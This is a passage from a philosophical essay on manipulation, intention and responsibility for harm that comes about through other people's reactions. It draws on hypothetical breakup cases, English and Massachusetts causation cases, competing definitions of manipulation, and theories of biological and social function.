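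*R v Pagett* shows how far the exceptions for self-defence and duty can reach. In June 1980, David Pagett abducted Gail Kinchen at gunpoint. She was 16, six months pregnant by him, and had recently left him. According to the Court of Appeal's 1983 judgment, he held her in front of him as a shield and fired at two police officers on a dark staircase. They fired back instinctively without seeing her, and she died of her wounds. A jury convicted Pagett of manslaughter, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. Lord Justice Robert Goff said that another person's act breaks the chain of causation only if it is "so independent" of the accused's act that it should count in law as the cause instead. The officers acted both in self-preservation and under a legal duty, and a skeleton argument published by Middle Temple, an English barristers' society, cites *Pagett* for the rule that neither kind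 of act is voluntary in this sense.

The exception for vulnerable people is harder to apply because vulnerability comes in degrees. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), decided by the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, Michelle Carter was 17 when her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, who was 18 and mentally ill, died by suicide. She had encouraged him for about two weeks. The trial judge found this conduct reckless but did not find that it caused his death. The judge found that Carter caused the death by telling Roy to go back to the attempt after he had broken it off. The higher court upheld her conviction for involuntary manslaughter because she had overpowered a vulnerable person's will. Carter's responsibility for the death therefore depended on how much of Roy's own will remained in what he did, which could change within two weeks.

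Even an informed choice does not always break the chain of causation. *The Doctrine of Causation* describes *R v Wallace*, in which a man's former girlfriend attacked him and left him with life-altering injuries. He chose an assisted death in Belgium, and his choice met that country's requirements for being informed and voluntary. The Court of Appeal nevertheless held that a jury should decide whether his choice broke the chain between the attack and his death. Some academic lawyers, including Andrew Simester, think that this departs from *Kennedy*. But *Wallace* accounts for the fact, which *Kennedy* leaves out, that a person can choose with full information among options that someone else has made terrible.

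### Hidden facts and hidden motives

Dana's friends are neither children nor under threat, so the only exceptions that could cover them are deception and mistake. The outcome of Benjamin Field's case, which the UK Supreme Court decided on 2 December 2026, depended on what a person must be mistaken about for his choice to no longer be informed.

Field pretended to love Peter Farquhar, a 69-year-old retired teacher, and persuaded him to change his will. Farquhar died in 2015 after consuming whisky and a sedative. The prosecution alleged that Field, intending to kill him, had given him one or both of these or had smothered him. Field admitted fraud but denied murder. The judge told the jury that they could find that Field had caused Farquhar's death even if Farquhar had agreed to drink, unless Farquhar knew that Field meant the drink to kill him. The jury convicted Field of murder in 2019.

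The Court of Appeal first upheld the conviction by comparing Farquhar to a weak swimmer. Someone encourages the swimmer to go into the water and promises to help if he gets into difficulty, but secretly intends to let him drown. The swimmer doesn't know how dangerous his swim is, and the judges reasoned that Farquhar similarly thought he was drinking with someone who would look after him. In 2026 a different panel of the Court of Appeal rejected the comparison. The swimmer goes in because of the promise, but no evidence suggested that Farquhar drank because he expected Field to take care of him.

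The Supreme Court agreed that the judge had misdirected the jury, and Field now faces a retrial. LBC's *Church warden jailed over murder of retired teacher to face retrial* quotes Lord Leggatt's explanation that the effects of alcohol do not depend on the intention of whoever pours it. Field's barrister had made the same point with an example. If a man who has long wanted his companion dead hands over car keys at the companion's request, and the companion dies in a traffic accident, the man's secret wish does not make handing over the keys murder. By contrast, the Court of Appeal remarked that if the prosecution could prove Field had secretly given Farquhar a drug, intending that he would then drink and die, it would have a perfectly straightforward case of murder.

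There are likewise two things that Dana's friends may not know. They don't know about her part in the breakup, which bears directly on whether Rob deserves to lose them. This gap is the same in all five versions. If the friends' mistake keeps the chain of causation intact, it does so for unlucky Dana as much as for vengeful Dana. (Since Dana believes her own account, "mistake" is a better word for it than "deception".)

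Vengeful Dana's friends also don't know that she wants them to drop Rob. Her motive is part of the evidence they need to judge her story, so without it they are less well informed than knowing Dana's friends. How persuasive a story is depends on who tells it, as Krems and colleagues found when they hinted that the speaker was jealous. We therefore can't apply Lord Leggatt's remark here and say that her motive changes nothing about what her friends are choosing, as we could with whisky, which is equally strong whoever pours it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar thought about manipulation in general, that people who don't know someone's true intentions may fail to consider whether to resist her influence.

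### Blame is not a fixed sum

Courts have to decide whether the chain of causation is broken, because a defendant is either guilty of manslaughter or not, but moral blame need not be all or nothing. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in a 1985 article on intervening agents that another person's free choice does not in itself reduce the first agent's responsibility for what follows.

Suppose that one of the friends, Ben, has disliked Rob for years. He hears vengeful Dana's story, suspects that it is one-sided, and drops Rob with relief. Ben is more to blame than a friend who sincerely believed her, but it doesn't follow that Dana is less to blame. She said the same words with the same hope in either case, and she had no idea what Ben felt about Rob. It would be strange if she were less to blame just because her friend happened to be spiteful.

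Several people can each be fully to blame for the same harm. Two people who break a window together can both be fully to blame for breaking it, just as five people who together push a car into a lake are not each guilty of a fifth of a bad act. The contrary view is plausible because people think of responsibility as something to divide, as some kinds of liability are. If the window costs £300 to replace and one culprit pays £200, the other owes only £100. So if several people owe Rob a share of some cost, one person's payment may reduce what the others owe, but it does not reduce anyone's blame.

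Sometimes one person's blame does go down as another's goes up. The officers in *Pagett* were much less to blame for Gail Kinchen's death than they would have been if they had fired at an unarmed man. But this is because Pagett was shooting at them from behind her, and that same fact both excuses them and makes him blameworthy. Ben's dislike of Rob makes Ben blameworthy but does not excuse Dana.

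The first person can still be responsible even if the chain of causation is broken. Simester argues, following Williams, that someone who encourages another person's crime should be liable as an accomplice, for helping or encouraging it, and that courts shouldn't stretch the idea of causation to cover him. The prosecution in *Kennedy* couldn't use this argument, because the man who died had committed no crime for Kennedy to be an accomplice to. Moral blame doesn't require the other person to have committed a crime. If the friends themselves wrong Rob by dropping him without hearing his side, Dana can be to blame for encouraging it, even on the view that only they caused it.

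Taken too far, though, Zimmerman's view would make people answerable for everything that others predictably do. Suppose a woman leaves a violent partner, knowing that he will smash up their flat when he finds out. His reaction is as predictable as anything the friends do, but she is not to blame for the damage. The best explanation is that she had a right to leave, and that people do not have to arrange their lives around the wrongs that others threaten to commit. His free choice matters because it affects what anyone could have demanded of her, not because it relieves her of blame, since she incurred none by leaving.

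### Foreseeing, relying and arranging

The woman who leaves only foresees her partner's reaction, and would be delighted if he stayed calm. Knowing Dana also only foresees her friends' reaction, but her excuse is weaker. Her friends are not threatening anyone, and are responding in good faith to a story that leaves out half of what happened. She could tell them the rest and still get the comfort she came for.

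When a person relies on other people's reaction, as Kamm's party host does, or the version of Dana who would keep quiet if Rob were going to stay, that reaction is one of her reasons for acting. This version of Dana cannot describe the friends' decision as an unwelcome surprise, and she has made her evening depend on harm to Rob.

Vengeful Dana arranges the reaction by telling the most easily shocked friend first and letting him tell the others. It would be odd for her to plead that the friends chose for themselves, because her plan works through their choices. In Hart and Honoré's statement of the principle, the second person exploits a situation that the first has created, but here Dana is the first person and she is exploiting the friends.

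The law does not always follow morality here. If a jury decides that Farquhar knew what he was drinking and taking, the law will treat his death as his own doing, even if Field planned for it over several years. That seems defensible for a murder conviction, which requires a killing as well as a wish to kill, but it would not be a good reason to think better of Field.

The particular way Dana steers her friends isn't inevitable, though she might also say that friends always take sides after a breakup, so someone was going to lose them anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good reply to this kind of argument. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people, and he takes advantage of this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The crowd made it inevitable that he would bump into people, but not that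 he would bump his rival out of the door.

### Changing a mind and changing a situation

In all of these versions, Dana gets the effect by changing what the friends believe. Joel Rudinow's malingerer, who wants a hospital bed, fools only the police officer. The psychiatrist knows he is faking, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit him.

On Hart and Honoré's principle, neither the officer nor the psychiatrist breaks the chain of causation. The officer's act is not informed, and the psychiatrist's is not free in the relevant sense, because she is acting under a duty. The malingerer has therefore caused his own admission by two different routes. The trick would fail if the officer learned the truth. The psychiatrist already knows the truth, but she is still bound by her duty unless the rule is changed or a superior with the authority to make an exception does so. The officer can complain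 of being lied to, and the psychiatrist of being forced to act.

Pagett changed the officers' situation, and they would have been in danger even if they had understood him perfectly. According to the court's findings, Carter influenced Roy's mind, though through pressure rather than false information.

Dana starts by changing what people believe but may end up changing their situations too. Suppose that after a few weeks half the group refuses to be in a room with Rob. Priya, who is organising the summer trip, has heard both sides and thinks Dana's account is unfair. But if she invites Rob, six people will pull out and she will lose the deposit on the house, so she leaves him off the list. Correcting the story for Priya would achieve nothing, because she never believed it, so someone has to correct it for the other six.

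This also makes mediated harm harder to undo than it looks. When habitual Dana realises what she has been doing and tells everyone the full story, she may change most of their minds within a week, but the house will be full by then.

### When the reaction is the right one

Turning people against someone doesn't always wrong him. Suppose Nina finds out that her ex, Tom, has been taking money from the group's holiday fund. She shows the friends the bank statements, and they drop him, as she foresaw and wanted. Tom still has very little to complain about. Nina and vengeful Dana both aim to have someone excluded, and both do it through their friends, so neither fact can explain why Tom's complaint is so much weaker than Rob's.

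It seems largely right to say that Tom's friends are responding to good reasons and Rob's are not, as long as "good reasons" means reasons in the facts. Rob's friends are not being unreasonable, because dropping him may be quite sensible given what Dana has told them, but the facts give them no good reason to do it. So the test has to be whether the facts support the reaction, not whether the people reacting are thinking well.

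Even then, *Pagett* seems to be a counterexample. The officers had an excellent reason to shoot back, since a man really was firing a shotgun at them. If a justified reaction relieved the person who provoked it of responsibility, Pagett would have been relieved. Instead, he was held responsible in large part because their reaction was justified.

The two cases are consistent because in both the responsibility goes to the person whose wrongdoing made the reaction appropriate. Pagett gave the officers their reason to shoot by attacking them. Tom gave the friends their reason to drop him by stealing, and Nina only told them about it. Dana differs from Nina because her friends' reason for acting comes partly from what she left out. If she had told them everything and they had still thought Rob behaved badly enough to lose their friendship, she would be much closer to Nina.

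A speaker isn't in Nina's position just because what she says is true. Someone who tells a man's bigoted relatives that he is gay, knowing that they will throw him out, may be telling the truth. But he has given them no good reason to throw him out, and she knows they will misuse what she tells them. If she told them in order to get him thrown out, the truth of what she said is no defence.

Even when other people react as they should, the person who prompted the reaction can still be at fault. If Nina had accused Tom on a hunch and found the statements only later, Tom would still have little ground for complaint about losing his friends, but she would have taken a serious risk with the reputation of a man who, for all she knew, was innocent. If she spends the evening enjoying his disgrace, her friends may reasonably think less of her, even though they are glad she told them.

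### What the route changes

Other people's involvement therefore matters in three ways. It can determine whether the first agent caused the harm in the legal sense, as it did for Kennedy. It means that others are answerable for their own part, so Rob can fairly ask his friends why none of them rang him. It also affects what anyone could have foreseen. Dana knows how her friends behave after a breakup, but she may not know that one of them is married to Rob's boss. If Rob loses his job over the story, even vengeful Dana neither aimed at that nor knew it would happen, although she may have been careless about how far her story would spread.

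Harm that comes about through another person's reaction does not change what the agent was aiming at. Pagett needed Gail Kinchen alive as a shield when he came out onto the staircase, yet he was guilty of her manslaughter. If the prosecution is right, Field wanted Farquhar dead, but he may still not have caused the death in law. If the friends had listened to vengeful Dana, phoned Rob and invited him on the trip anyway, she would have done him no harm, but he would still have had good reason to keep away from her.

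## Does manipulation require an intention to manipulate?

The five versions of Dana differ in what she wants or expects to happen to Rob, but this doesn't determine what she intends to do to the friends, who are the people she would be manipulating. Someone who wants revenge can still give a fair account that includes her own failings, hoping the truth will be enough, while someone who wishes her ex no harm can exaggerate her distress to get more sympathy.

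What Dana manipulates the friends into doing also matters. In one version of the case, she knows they will drop Rob but doesn't aim at it. If she manipulates them in that version, she manipulates them into comforting her, and their dropping Rob is only a side effect.

Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, calls it "more or less uncontroversial" that manipulative actions aim to influence people in the direction the manipulator wants. Philosophers disagree about what else, if anything, a manipulator must have in mind.

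### Meaning to hide or mislead

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* groups their definition with theories that require an intention. It objects to the definition because clear cases of manipulation are often not hidden.

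A teenager who nags her parents for a new phone is one such case. They know what she wants and how she is trying to get it, and the nagging may still work. Radim Bělohrad thinks that manipulators hide their real intentions, but the teenager hides neither her intentions nor her methods. His definition fits vengeful Dana much better, because she lets her friends think she only wants comfort.

In a 2025 article, Massimo Renzo gives a definition that can cover open tactics too. On his view, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons for acting, in order to make her either fail to do what she has reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. A teenager who nags so that her parents will be too tired to think is therefore manipulating them. She probably isn't manipulating them if she keeps asking only because asking often works.

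Vengeful Dana is a harder case for Renzo. She believes her own story, so she may well think that the friends have every reason to drop Rob and that she is helping them see it. Renzo could say that she wants them to drop him for the wrong reason, such as pity for her. But she may not care why they drop him, as long as they do.

Robert Noggle's early definition, from 1996, has a similar problem. He held that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards, such as truth for beliefs, and that the relevant standards are the manipulator's own. By her own standards, Dana is spreading the truth. Jason Hanna would go by the facts instead, but that doesn't show that Dana has the required intention, because she can mislead her friends without intending to. If manipulation requires an intention to lead people astray, sincere fanatics hardly ever manipulate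 anyone, which is hard to believe.

A different problem is whether someone can manipulate others with good arguments. In an example from *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014), James will inherit money if his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques is convinced that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. James finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, hoping that he will kill himself. Jacques thinks them over carefully, accepts them and kills himself. Gorin considers this manipulation even though James did nothing to impair his cousin's reasoning.

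Whether Renzo could agree depends on what he means by reasons. If he means the reasons Jacques thought he had, James helped Jacques respond to them. If he means the reasons Jacques actually had, Jacques had plenty of reason to live, and James intended him to act against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects more generally that theories of this type need to specify which reasons they are about.

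### An aim plus recklessness

In a 2014 chapter whose title borrows the legal term *mens rea* (guilty mind), Marcia Baron argues that "a combination of intent and recklessness" is enough for manipulation. The manipulator aims to get the other person to do what she wants and is reckless in how she goes about it. Harrison (2015) explains in *Manipulation* that the intention doesn't have to be conscious and can be just an intention to influence someone.

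This account fits the case of vengeful Dana well. She wants the friends to drop Rob and takes little care to give them a fair picture of him. Her sincerity is not much of a defence, and neither is the sincere fanatic's, because people can be reckless with stories they believe.

Knowing Dana could also be reckless in how she seeks comfort. Suppose she suspects she is leaving something out, but carries on because the full story would earn her less sympathy. Then she meets both of Baron's conditions. If it never occurs to her that the story is one-sided, a criminal lawyer would call her negligent at most.

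Baron's conditions are therefore hard to combine if "reckless" has its legal meaning, because a manipulator could be unaware of her aim but would have to be aware of the risk in her methods. Some people know that they are exaggerating and never ask themselves why. But others notice neither their aim nor the risk, and to include them Baron would have to use "reckless" more loosely, for people who don't care how they influence others.

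James is a problem for her too, because he takes great care over his arguments but his goal is appalling. Harrison reports that Gorin, writing in the same volume as Baron, allows for such cases. On Gorin's view, a manipulator may be indifferent either to whether her methods track reasons or to whether the other person has good reason to do what she wants.

### Joan's presents

In a chapter from the same volume, Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. Manne tells the story so that the presents seem to be a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, even though Joan does not seem to consciously intend this. Manne later goes further and suggests that people can behave manipulatively "despite consciously intending not to".

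One explanation is that Joan has an intention she isn't aware of. In an earlier workshop draft, *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, Manne takes this view of manipulative behaviour in general. She holds that it has to be intentional, but that a person can act intentionally without the act being entirely deliberate or transparent to her. Anscombe would disagree, because on her view nobody does something intentionally without knowing it.

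Bratman's signs of intention are more useful, since Joan's relatives can look for them without knowing what she thinks. Suppose a niece starts visiting every week, and Joan's presents to her shrink to a normal size. A nephew thanks Joan warmly but stays away, and at Christmas he gets something even more expensive, with a note about how busy he must be. After several years of this, the relatives would have good evidence that Joan is using guilt to get their attention, whatever she says about her motives. If she were horrified to hear that her nephew felt guilty and switched to sending him a card, that would be evidence against it.

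The pattern could also exist without a hidden intention. If relatives tend to visit after Joan gives them a present, the visits may keep her giving presents even though she has never connected the two. To an observer, this would look much the same as an unconscious aim, at least until something changed and she had to adjust.

The relatives may deserve to feel guilty, which complicates the case. Manne says only that Joan thinks they should pay her more attention. If they have neglected a lonely old woman, a present that makes them uncomfortable might remind them of something they have good reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it may not be manipulative to make someone feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan, and the same could be true of a less serious failing. But if Joan would have sent the same presents to relatives who owed her nothing, that would count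 against her even if these relatives did owe her a visit.

### Choosing a method because it works

This last thought is close to the centre of Michael Klenk's theory. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he argues that manipulators all choose a way of influencing someone because they expect it to work, without caring whether it helps her see her reasons. His test for telling them from persuaders is whether they would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons to her, as a persuader would.

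A picture or a display of emotion can reveal reasons just as an argument can, if it makes someone more likely to recognise her reasons and act on them. When Dana cries, her friends learn that she needs company, which is a good reason to stay. But if she would have cried just as hard without needing company, because crying reliably gets them to stay, she is manipulating them.

Klenk thinks that definitions like Noggle's early one mistake a side effect for an aim. In one of his examples, a school cafeteria manager puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to pick it up. He wants them to eat salad, and he accepts as a side effect that they may choose it for no good reason. This seems right about the manager, but not about all manipulators. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, also says that a fraudster does not really care about deceiving his victim and only wants the money. That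 is true, but he needs the victim to believe the lie, so he aims at the false belief as a means to the money. If vengeful Dana hides her motive because the friends would otherwise discount her story, she aims at their ignorance in the same way.

The theory gives a clear answer about James, who chose sound arguments only because they would work on Jacques. It is less convincing about a politician who gives good arguments for protecting the environment, cares nothing about the environment, and wins. Klenk regards this as manipulation. But he does not think a marketer manipulates people by putting up a poster about the real benefits of a new medicine, even if the marketer doesn't care about the people who read it. The difference must be that the politician would have switched to bad arguments if they had won more votes, while the marketer would not have switched to a misleading poster. That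 is a good reason to distrust the politician, but a weaker reason to say he manipulated the voters this time, when he told them only true and relevant things.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk also requires non-manipulative influence to use a method that actually reveals reasons. He adds this condition because he thinks it should be possible to manipulate someone like Mr Spock, who can be influenced only with written proofs. The condition doesn't achieve this, since a proof reveals reasons to Spock whatever one's motives for showing it to him. It also counts honest failures as manipulation. A teacher who sincerely tries to explain something but only confuses the class has used a method that reveals no reasons, yet nobody would call her manipulative. The 2024 version is better because it leaves this condition out. It defines manipulation as influence with a goal, where the wish to reveal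 reasons does not explain the choice of means.

In the later version, Klenk describes manipulators as indifferent to whether their methods reveal reasons. He had called them careless, but that word made readers picture lazy people, and many manipulators plan meticulously, as Iago does to deceive Othello. The later version also no longer requires anyone to intend the influence, only that the influence has the function of affecting people. A website whose design makes it hard to cancel a subscription can therefore be manipulative even if no individual designer meant it to trap customers.

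Habitual Dana's story has the function of making the friends rally round, and she has never considered whether it gives them a fair idea of what happened. On the later version, she is probably manipulating them into rallying round, although she never planned to. She isn't manipulating them into dropping Rob, because their dropping him isn't what keeps the habit going.

### Mistakes and degrees

Noggle has since replaced his early definition with the Mistake Account (2025), which defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. In trickery, the mistake is a faulty mental state, such as a false belief. In pressure, it is acting against one's own better judgement, as the teenager's parents do if they buy the phone while still thinking that they shouldn't. Cohen doubts that pressure always works like this. A parent might reasonably decide that buying the phone is worth it for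 a quiet week.

The formula describes what happens to the target and includes nothing about intention. This makes it too broad, because a stranger who honestly tells you the wrong platform for your train has also influenced you by inducing a mistake. To exclude the stranger, we need to add a condition about the influencer, whether intention, recklessness or indifference. The friends' mistake about Rob is the same in all five versions, so it can't show in which versions Dana was manipulating them.

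Cohen's own theory, set out in a 2025 book, is that influence is manipulative to the extent that it resembles operating a person like a machine. Intending to influence someone in this way is one of the features that make the comparison apt. Others are that the influence gets into the person's head, exploits her psychological vulnerabilities, is not transparent, has effects she doesn't want, and departs from what people would expect in the situation. No single feature is necessary, and most come in degrees.

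On this view, an act done without an intention to manipulate is a less clear case of manipulation, but it can still be one. Vengeful Dana is close to the paradigm if she plans whom to tell first and hides her motive. Joan is further away, but she may still be exploiting her relatives' tendency to feel guilty. Habitual Dana is further still, because friends expect to hear about a breakup and are usually glad to help. This ordering seems right. The drawback is that Cohen's theory will not settle a dispute between two people who agree on all the features but disagree about whether they amount to manipulation.

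Allen Wood's definition of manipulation depends least on the manipulator's mental state. Harrison explains that Wood defines manipulation by its effect on the victim's freedom, so there can be manipulation without a manipulator. Baron objects to Wood's parallel claim about coercion, because when something other than a person makes you act, it is more natural to say that it forced you than that it coerced you. If a barking dog makes you cross the road, you lose the same freedom as you would if a person had threatened you, but the dog hasn't wronged you. The same objection applies to manipulation, since a run of rainy weekends may make a holiday brochure irresistible without the weather having manipulated anyone.

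### Too few manipulators or too many

Critics of definitions that require a complex intention often point to children. Mia, who is three, has learned that her father stays at bedtime if she whimpers. She isn't trying to corrupt his reasoning and may not even understand that he reasons, yet most parents would recognise her behaviour as manipulation. Adults who manipulate out of habit raise the same difficulty, because they still seem to be manipulating others when they no longer have to think about it. So do psychiatric patients whom staff describe as manipulative.

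The table applies four of the definitions to the same cases.

| Case | Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | Renzo | Baron | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teenager nags for a phone | No: the nagging is open | Only if she means to wear down her parents' judgement | Yes, if she is reckless about her methods | Yes, if she nags simply because it works |
| Vengeful Dana turns the friends against Rob | Unclear: the story is open but the motive is hidden | Unclear: she may think they ought to drop him | Yes, if she is reckless about giving a fair picture | Yes, if she would tell it whether or not it showed them good reasons |
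| Joan sends presents | Unclear: the relatives may well notice | Only if she has an unconscious intention | Yes, if she has an unconscious aim and is reckless | Yes, if the presents serve to get attention, whatever the relatives' reasons |
| James argues Jacques out of his faith | Unclear: the arguments are open but the motive is hidden | Depends on which reasons count | Unclear: his methods are careful | Yes |
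| Mia whimpers at bedtime | No, if her father can see what she is doing | No | Unclear: she has an aim but is too young to weigh risks | Yes |

Klenk's column has the most positive answers, and the main worry about his definition is that it covers too much. Cohen points out that people smile at a clerk to get better service and dress up for a job interview. They do these things because they work, and few of us would call them manipulative in ordinary circumstances. Klenk admits that his definition could become too broad, though he mainly worries that it would cover too many AI systems that generate text and images.

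Dropping every requirement about purpose creates a much worse problem, because some accidental influence then counts as manipulation. In an example from Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, someone unwittingly gives Daniel a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of an old relationship. That person has changed what Daniel wants without engaging his reason, but has not manipulated him. Klenk can exclude this case because he considers only influence that is not accidental. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) also excludes accidental influence, and allows either an intention or a function to make influence non-accidental.

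The best requirement therefore seems to be a weak one with two parts. First, the person must be trying to get a result, perhaps without realising it, or the result must explain why she keeps behaving this way. Second, she must be using a method that she would use whether or not it showed the other person good reasons. Mia, Joan and habitual Dana can all meet this requirement, but the stranger at the station and the person who upset Daniel do not. Smiling at a clerk still meets it, but Cohen's idea that manipulation comes in degrees helps with this case, because a smile is transparent and expected, and exploits hardly any weakness.

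### The act, the person and the blame

Meeting a requirement this weak can't justify every complaint people make about manipulation. "That was manipulative", "you are manipulative" and "you are to blame" are different accusations and need different evidence.

We can show that an act was manipulative by showing how the person chose her method. One of the friends could ask Dana why she left out her own part in the breakup. If she answers that they would have been less sympathetic, her story was manipulative, even if she never wished Rob any harm. She could also sincerely deny manipulating anyone and still have done it, since neither Baron nor Klenk requires her to have thought of her act as manipulation.

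To call someone manipulative is to criticise her character. Moore (2016) explains in *Manipulation* that Baron distinguishes manipulative acts from manipulativeness, a willingness to act this way for one's own ends. In a 2003 paper, Baron treated manipulativeness as a vice of excess in how much, and in what ways, one tries to steer other people. The opposite vice is steering them too little, for instance by letting a drunken guest drive home. A single act is weak evidence of manipulativeness. Vengeful Dana may have behaved terribly in the worst week of her life, while habitual Dana has told a similar one-sided story after five breakups. Habitual Dana may therefore be the more manipulative person, although she intends less.

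But even if her breakups had systematically harmed her exes, she would not have been manipulative if she had told the story fairly every time and her friends had always overreacted. Klenk's question about what someone would have done in other circumstances helps here. The politician who would have lied if lying had won more votes has a manipulative character, even if we decide that his honest speeches did not manipulate anyone.

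Klenk separates the definition of manipulation from its moral evaluation. Lovers may manipulate each other without doing anything wrong, and parents get small children to do things without explaining why, which becomes less acceptable as the children grow up. The cafeteria manager may have manipulated hundreds of pupils into eating salad and deserve thanks for it. To blame someone for manipulation, we also need to show that she owed the other person better treatment and could have been expected to provide it. Showing that she was reckless in Baron's sense comes close to this, because a reckless person is aware of the risk and has no good excuse for taking it. The intention that Renzo describes increases the blame. Mia is not reckless and does not have that intention, so her father can call her behaviour manipulative without blaming her.

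Friends who feel manipulated are not necessarily accusing anyone of a bad intention. Klenk argues in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* that people's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, regardless of the mental state of the person or thing that influenced them. If Othello had come to distrust Desdemona because of a bad dream, his jealousy would have been just as tragic, but he would not have been manipulated. So whether Dana's friends were manipulated depends partly on what she owed them. They could reasonably expect to hear about her own part in the breakup before they ended a friendship over it, but not in the first half hour, when she was in tears and no one had yet mentioned the summer trip.

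## Behaviour that persists because of its effect on others

Habitual Dana never decided to leave her own part out of the story, but it is hardly a coincidence that she tells the version that earns her the most sympathy. People learn what works without noticing that they are learning it, so an effect can be unintended without being an accident. Philosophers of biology have studied such effects closely to explain how a heart can be *for* pumping blood when nobody designed it.

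### Wright's analysis and Millikan's history

Larry Wright gave the best-known analysis of function in 1973. *Teleological Notions in Biology* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1996) summarises it as follows: the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Pumping blood is a function of hearts, since animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. Holding up glasses is not a function of noses, even though noses do it, because that is not why people have them. According to Godfrey-Smith's *Functions* (1993), much of the work of the next twenty years refined Wright's idea.

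This account of function needed refining because it covers too much. In an example from Christopher Boorse, a hose leaks chlorine gas, which knocks out the scientist who was about to mend the hose. The leak persists because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because of the leak, but releasing gas is not the leak's function.

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, avoids this by defining function in terms of history. Roughly, a thing has the function of producing an effect if it is a copy of earlier things that had that effect, and it exists because they had it. The leak isn't a copy of earlier leaks, but Dana's story about Rob is more or less a copy of the stories she told about four earlier boyfriends, with the names changed. Millikan means her definition to cover learned behaviour and customs as well as organs. So if Dana tells the story this way because the earlier versions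 rallied her friends, its function is to rally them.

It keeps that function on a night when the friends are tired and go home early, just as a diseased heart is still for pumping. But the same words can lack that function. Millikan imagines a molecule-for-molecule double of you that forms by chance, and she says its heart has no function because it has the wrong history. She knows many people find this hard to accept, and compares the double's heart to fool's gold. Unlucky Dana is a little like the double, since she has no earlier breakups to learn from. Someone who heard both Danas on a single evening could not tell which one had the habit.

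The function of a behaviour can also change. Feathers may have spread because they attracted mates, and lasted because they kept animals warm or helped them fly. Perhaps Dana's first boyfriend did behave terribly and a story with one villain was accurate, but the story's function now depends on why she still tells it that way.

### The feedback loop

Sociologists have used similar explanations for whole societies. In 1949, Robert Merton distinguished manifest functions, which the participants intend and recognise, from latent functions, which they neither intend nor recognise. His example was the rain ceremonies of the Hopi people of Arizona, which don't produce rain but bring the group's scattered members together and strengthen their shared identity.

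Jon Elster thought that social scientists were far too quick to explain practices by their benefits to a group. A ceremony can hold a group together and still survive for another reason, such as a belief that it brings rain. Elster required such an explanation to show that the practice has the effect, that the effect is good for the group, that the people producing it don't intend it, that the group doesn't recognise where it comes from, and that the effect keeps the practice going through a feedback loop that passes through the group. He found very few explanations in social science that met all these conditions. The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that we can have good evidence for a functional explanation before we know the mechanism, as naturalists did before Darwin. That seems right, but such evidence is a reason to look for the mechanism.

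B. F. Skinner's 1981 article "Selection by Consequences" explains individual habits by comparing learning to natural selection. Behaviour that has had rewarding consequences becomes more frequent, and the person need not know why.

Elster's conditions reveal a complication in Dana's case. She rings her friends because she wants comfort, and that aim explains the calls without a theory of functions. But she has never aimed at the extra warmth she gets by leaving things out of her story, so her friends' rallying has to explain why she leaves them out.

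For that to be true, the friends must be responding to how she tells the story, not just to how wretched she looks, and their warmth must have made her more likely to tell it that way again. Four breakups could be enough for her to learn this, because each one involves weeks of conversations in which she can see which details make people lean in and which make them look at their drinks.

Dana may instead leave out her own part because she has forgotten it, since people tend to remember their quarrels in a way that favours themselves. Her diary, which she writes only for herself, would be good evidence. Her friends' sympathy probably shaped the story if the diary is full of things she regrets saying to Rob, but probably didn't if the diary is just as one-sided.

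It would also help to see what happened if Dana's friends stopped rallying and just nodded and changed the subject. A person with a plan gives it up once she believes it can't work, but a habit fades more slowly. Psychologists who stop rewarding a behaviour often see a burst of it before it declines. If Dana is acting out of habit, she might tell more people at first, making Rob look worse each time, and begin to tell the story differently only after her next breakup or the one after that. The habit would probably last longer if her friends had rallied only some of the time before they stopped. The burst alone would prove little, because a vengeful Dana would also try harder at first.

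### Regular effects that explain nothing

A heart makes a thumping sound with every beat, but animals don't have hearts because of the sound. Elliott Sober illustrated the difference with a toy that lets only the smallest balls fall to the bottom. All the smallest balls are green, so the green ones always end up at the bottom, but they get there because they are small.

The loss of Dana's boyfriends may be like the colour of the balls. It happens after every breakup and does damage, but she might have the same habit if it never happened. Some philosophers would still call it a function. Robert Cummins uses the word for any contribution that a part makes to what a larger system can do. Millikan grants that clouds function as rain-makers in that sense, although they have no purpose. Dana's story likewise functions as a way of removing people from the group. If a friend tells her, "The function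 of your stories is to get rid of people," he may have shown only that they have a function in Cummins's sense.

He could find out more by comforting Dana while still inviting Rob to things, and persuading the others to do the same. If she is content with this, the exclusions were a by-product. If the comfort no longer satisfies her and she talks about Rob more than ever, his absence was probably part of the reward, perhaps because parties are easier without him. This could be true without her realising it. The psychologist Marsha Linehan makes the same distinction between function and intention in her work on self-harm. The test is also the kindest remedy, because Dana still gets comfort without Rob losing his friends.

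### Crickets

In biology, "manipulation" does not imply that anyone has a plan. In a 1978 chapter on animal signals, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued against the idea that animals signal to share information. They thought natural selection favours signals that make other animals do what benefits the signaller. A male cricket, for example, sings and the female walks to his burrow without being dragged, and neither of them needs to understand why.

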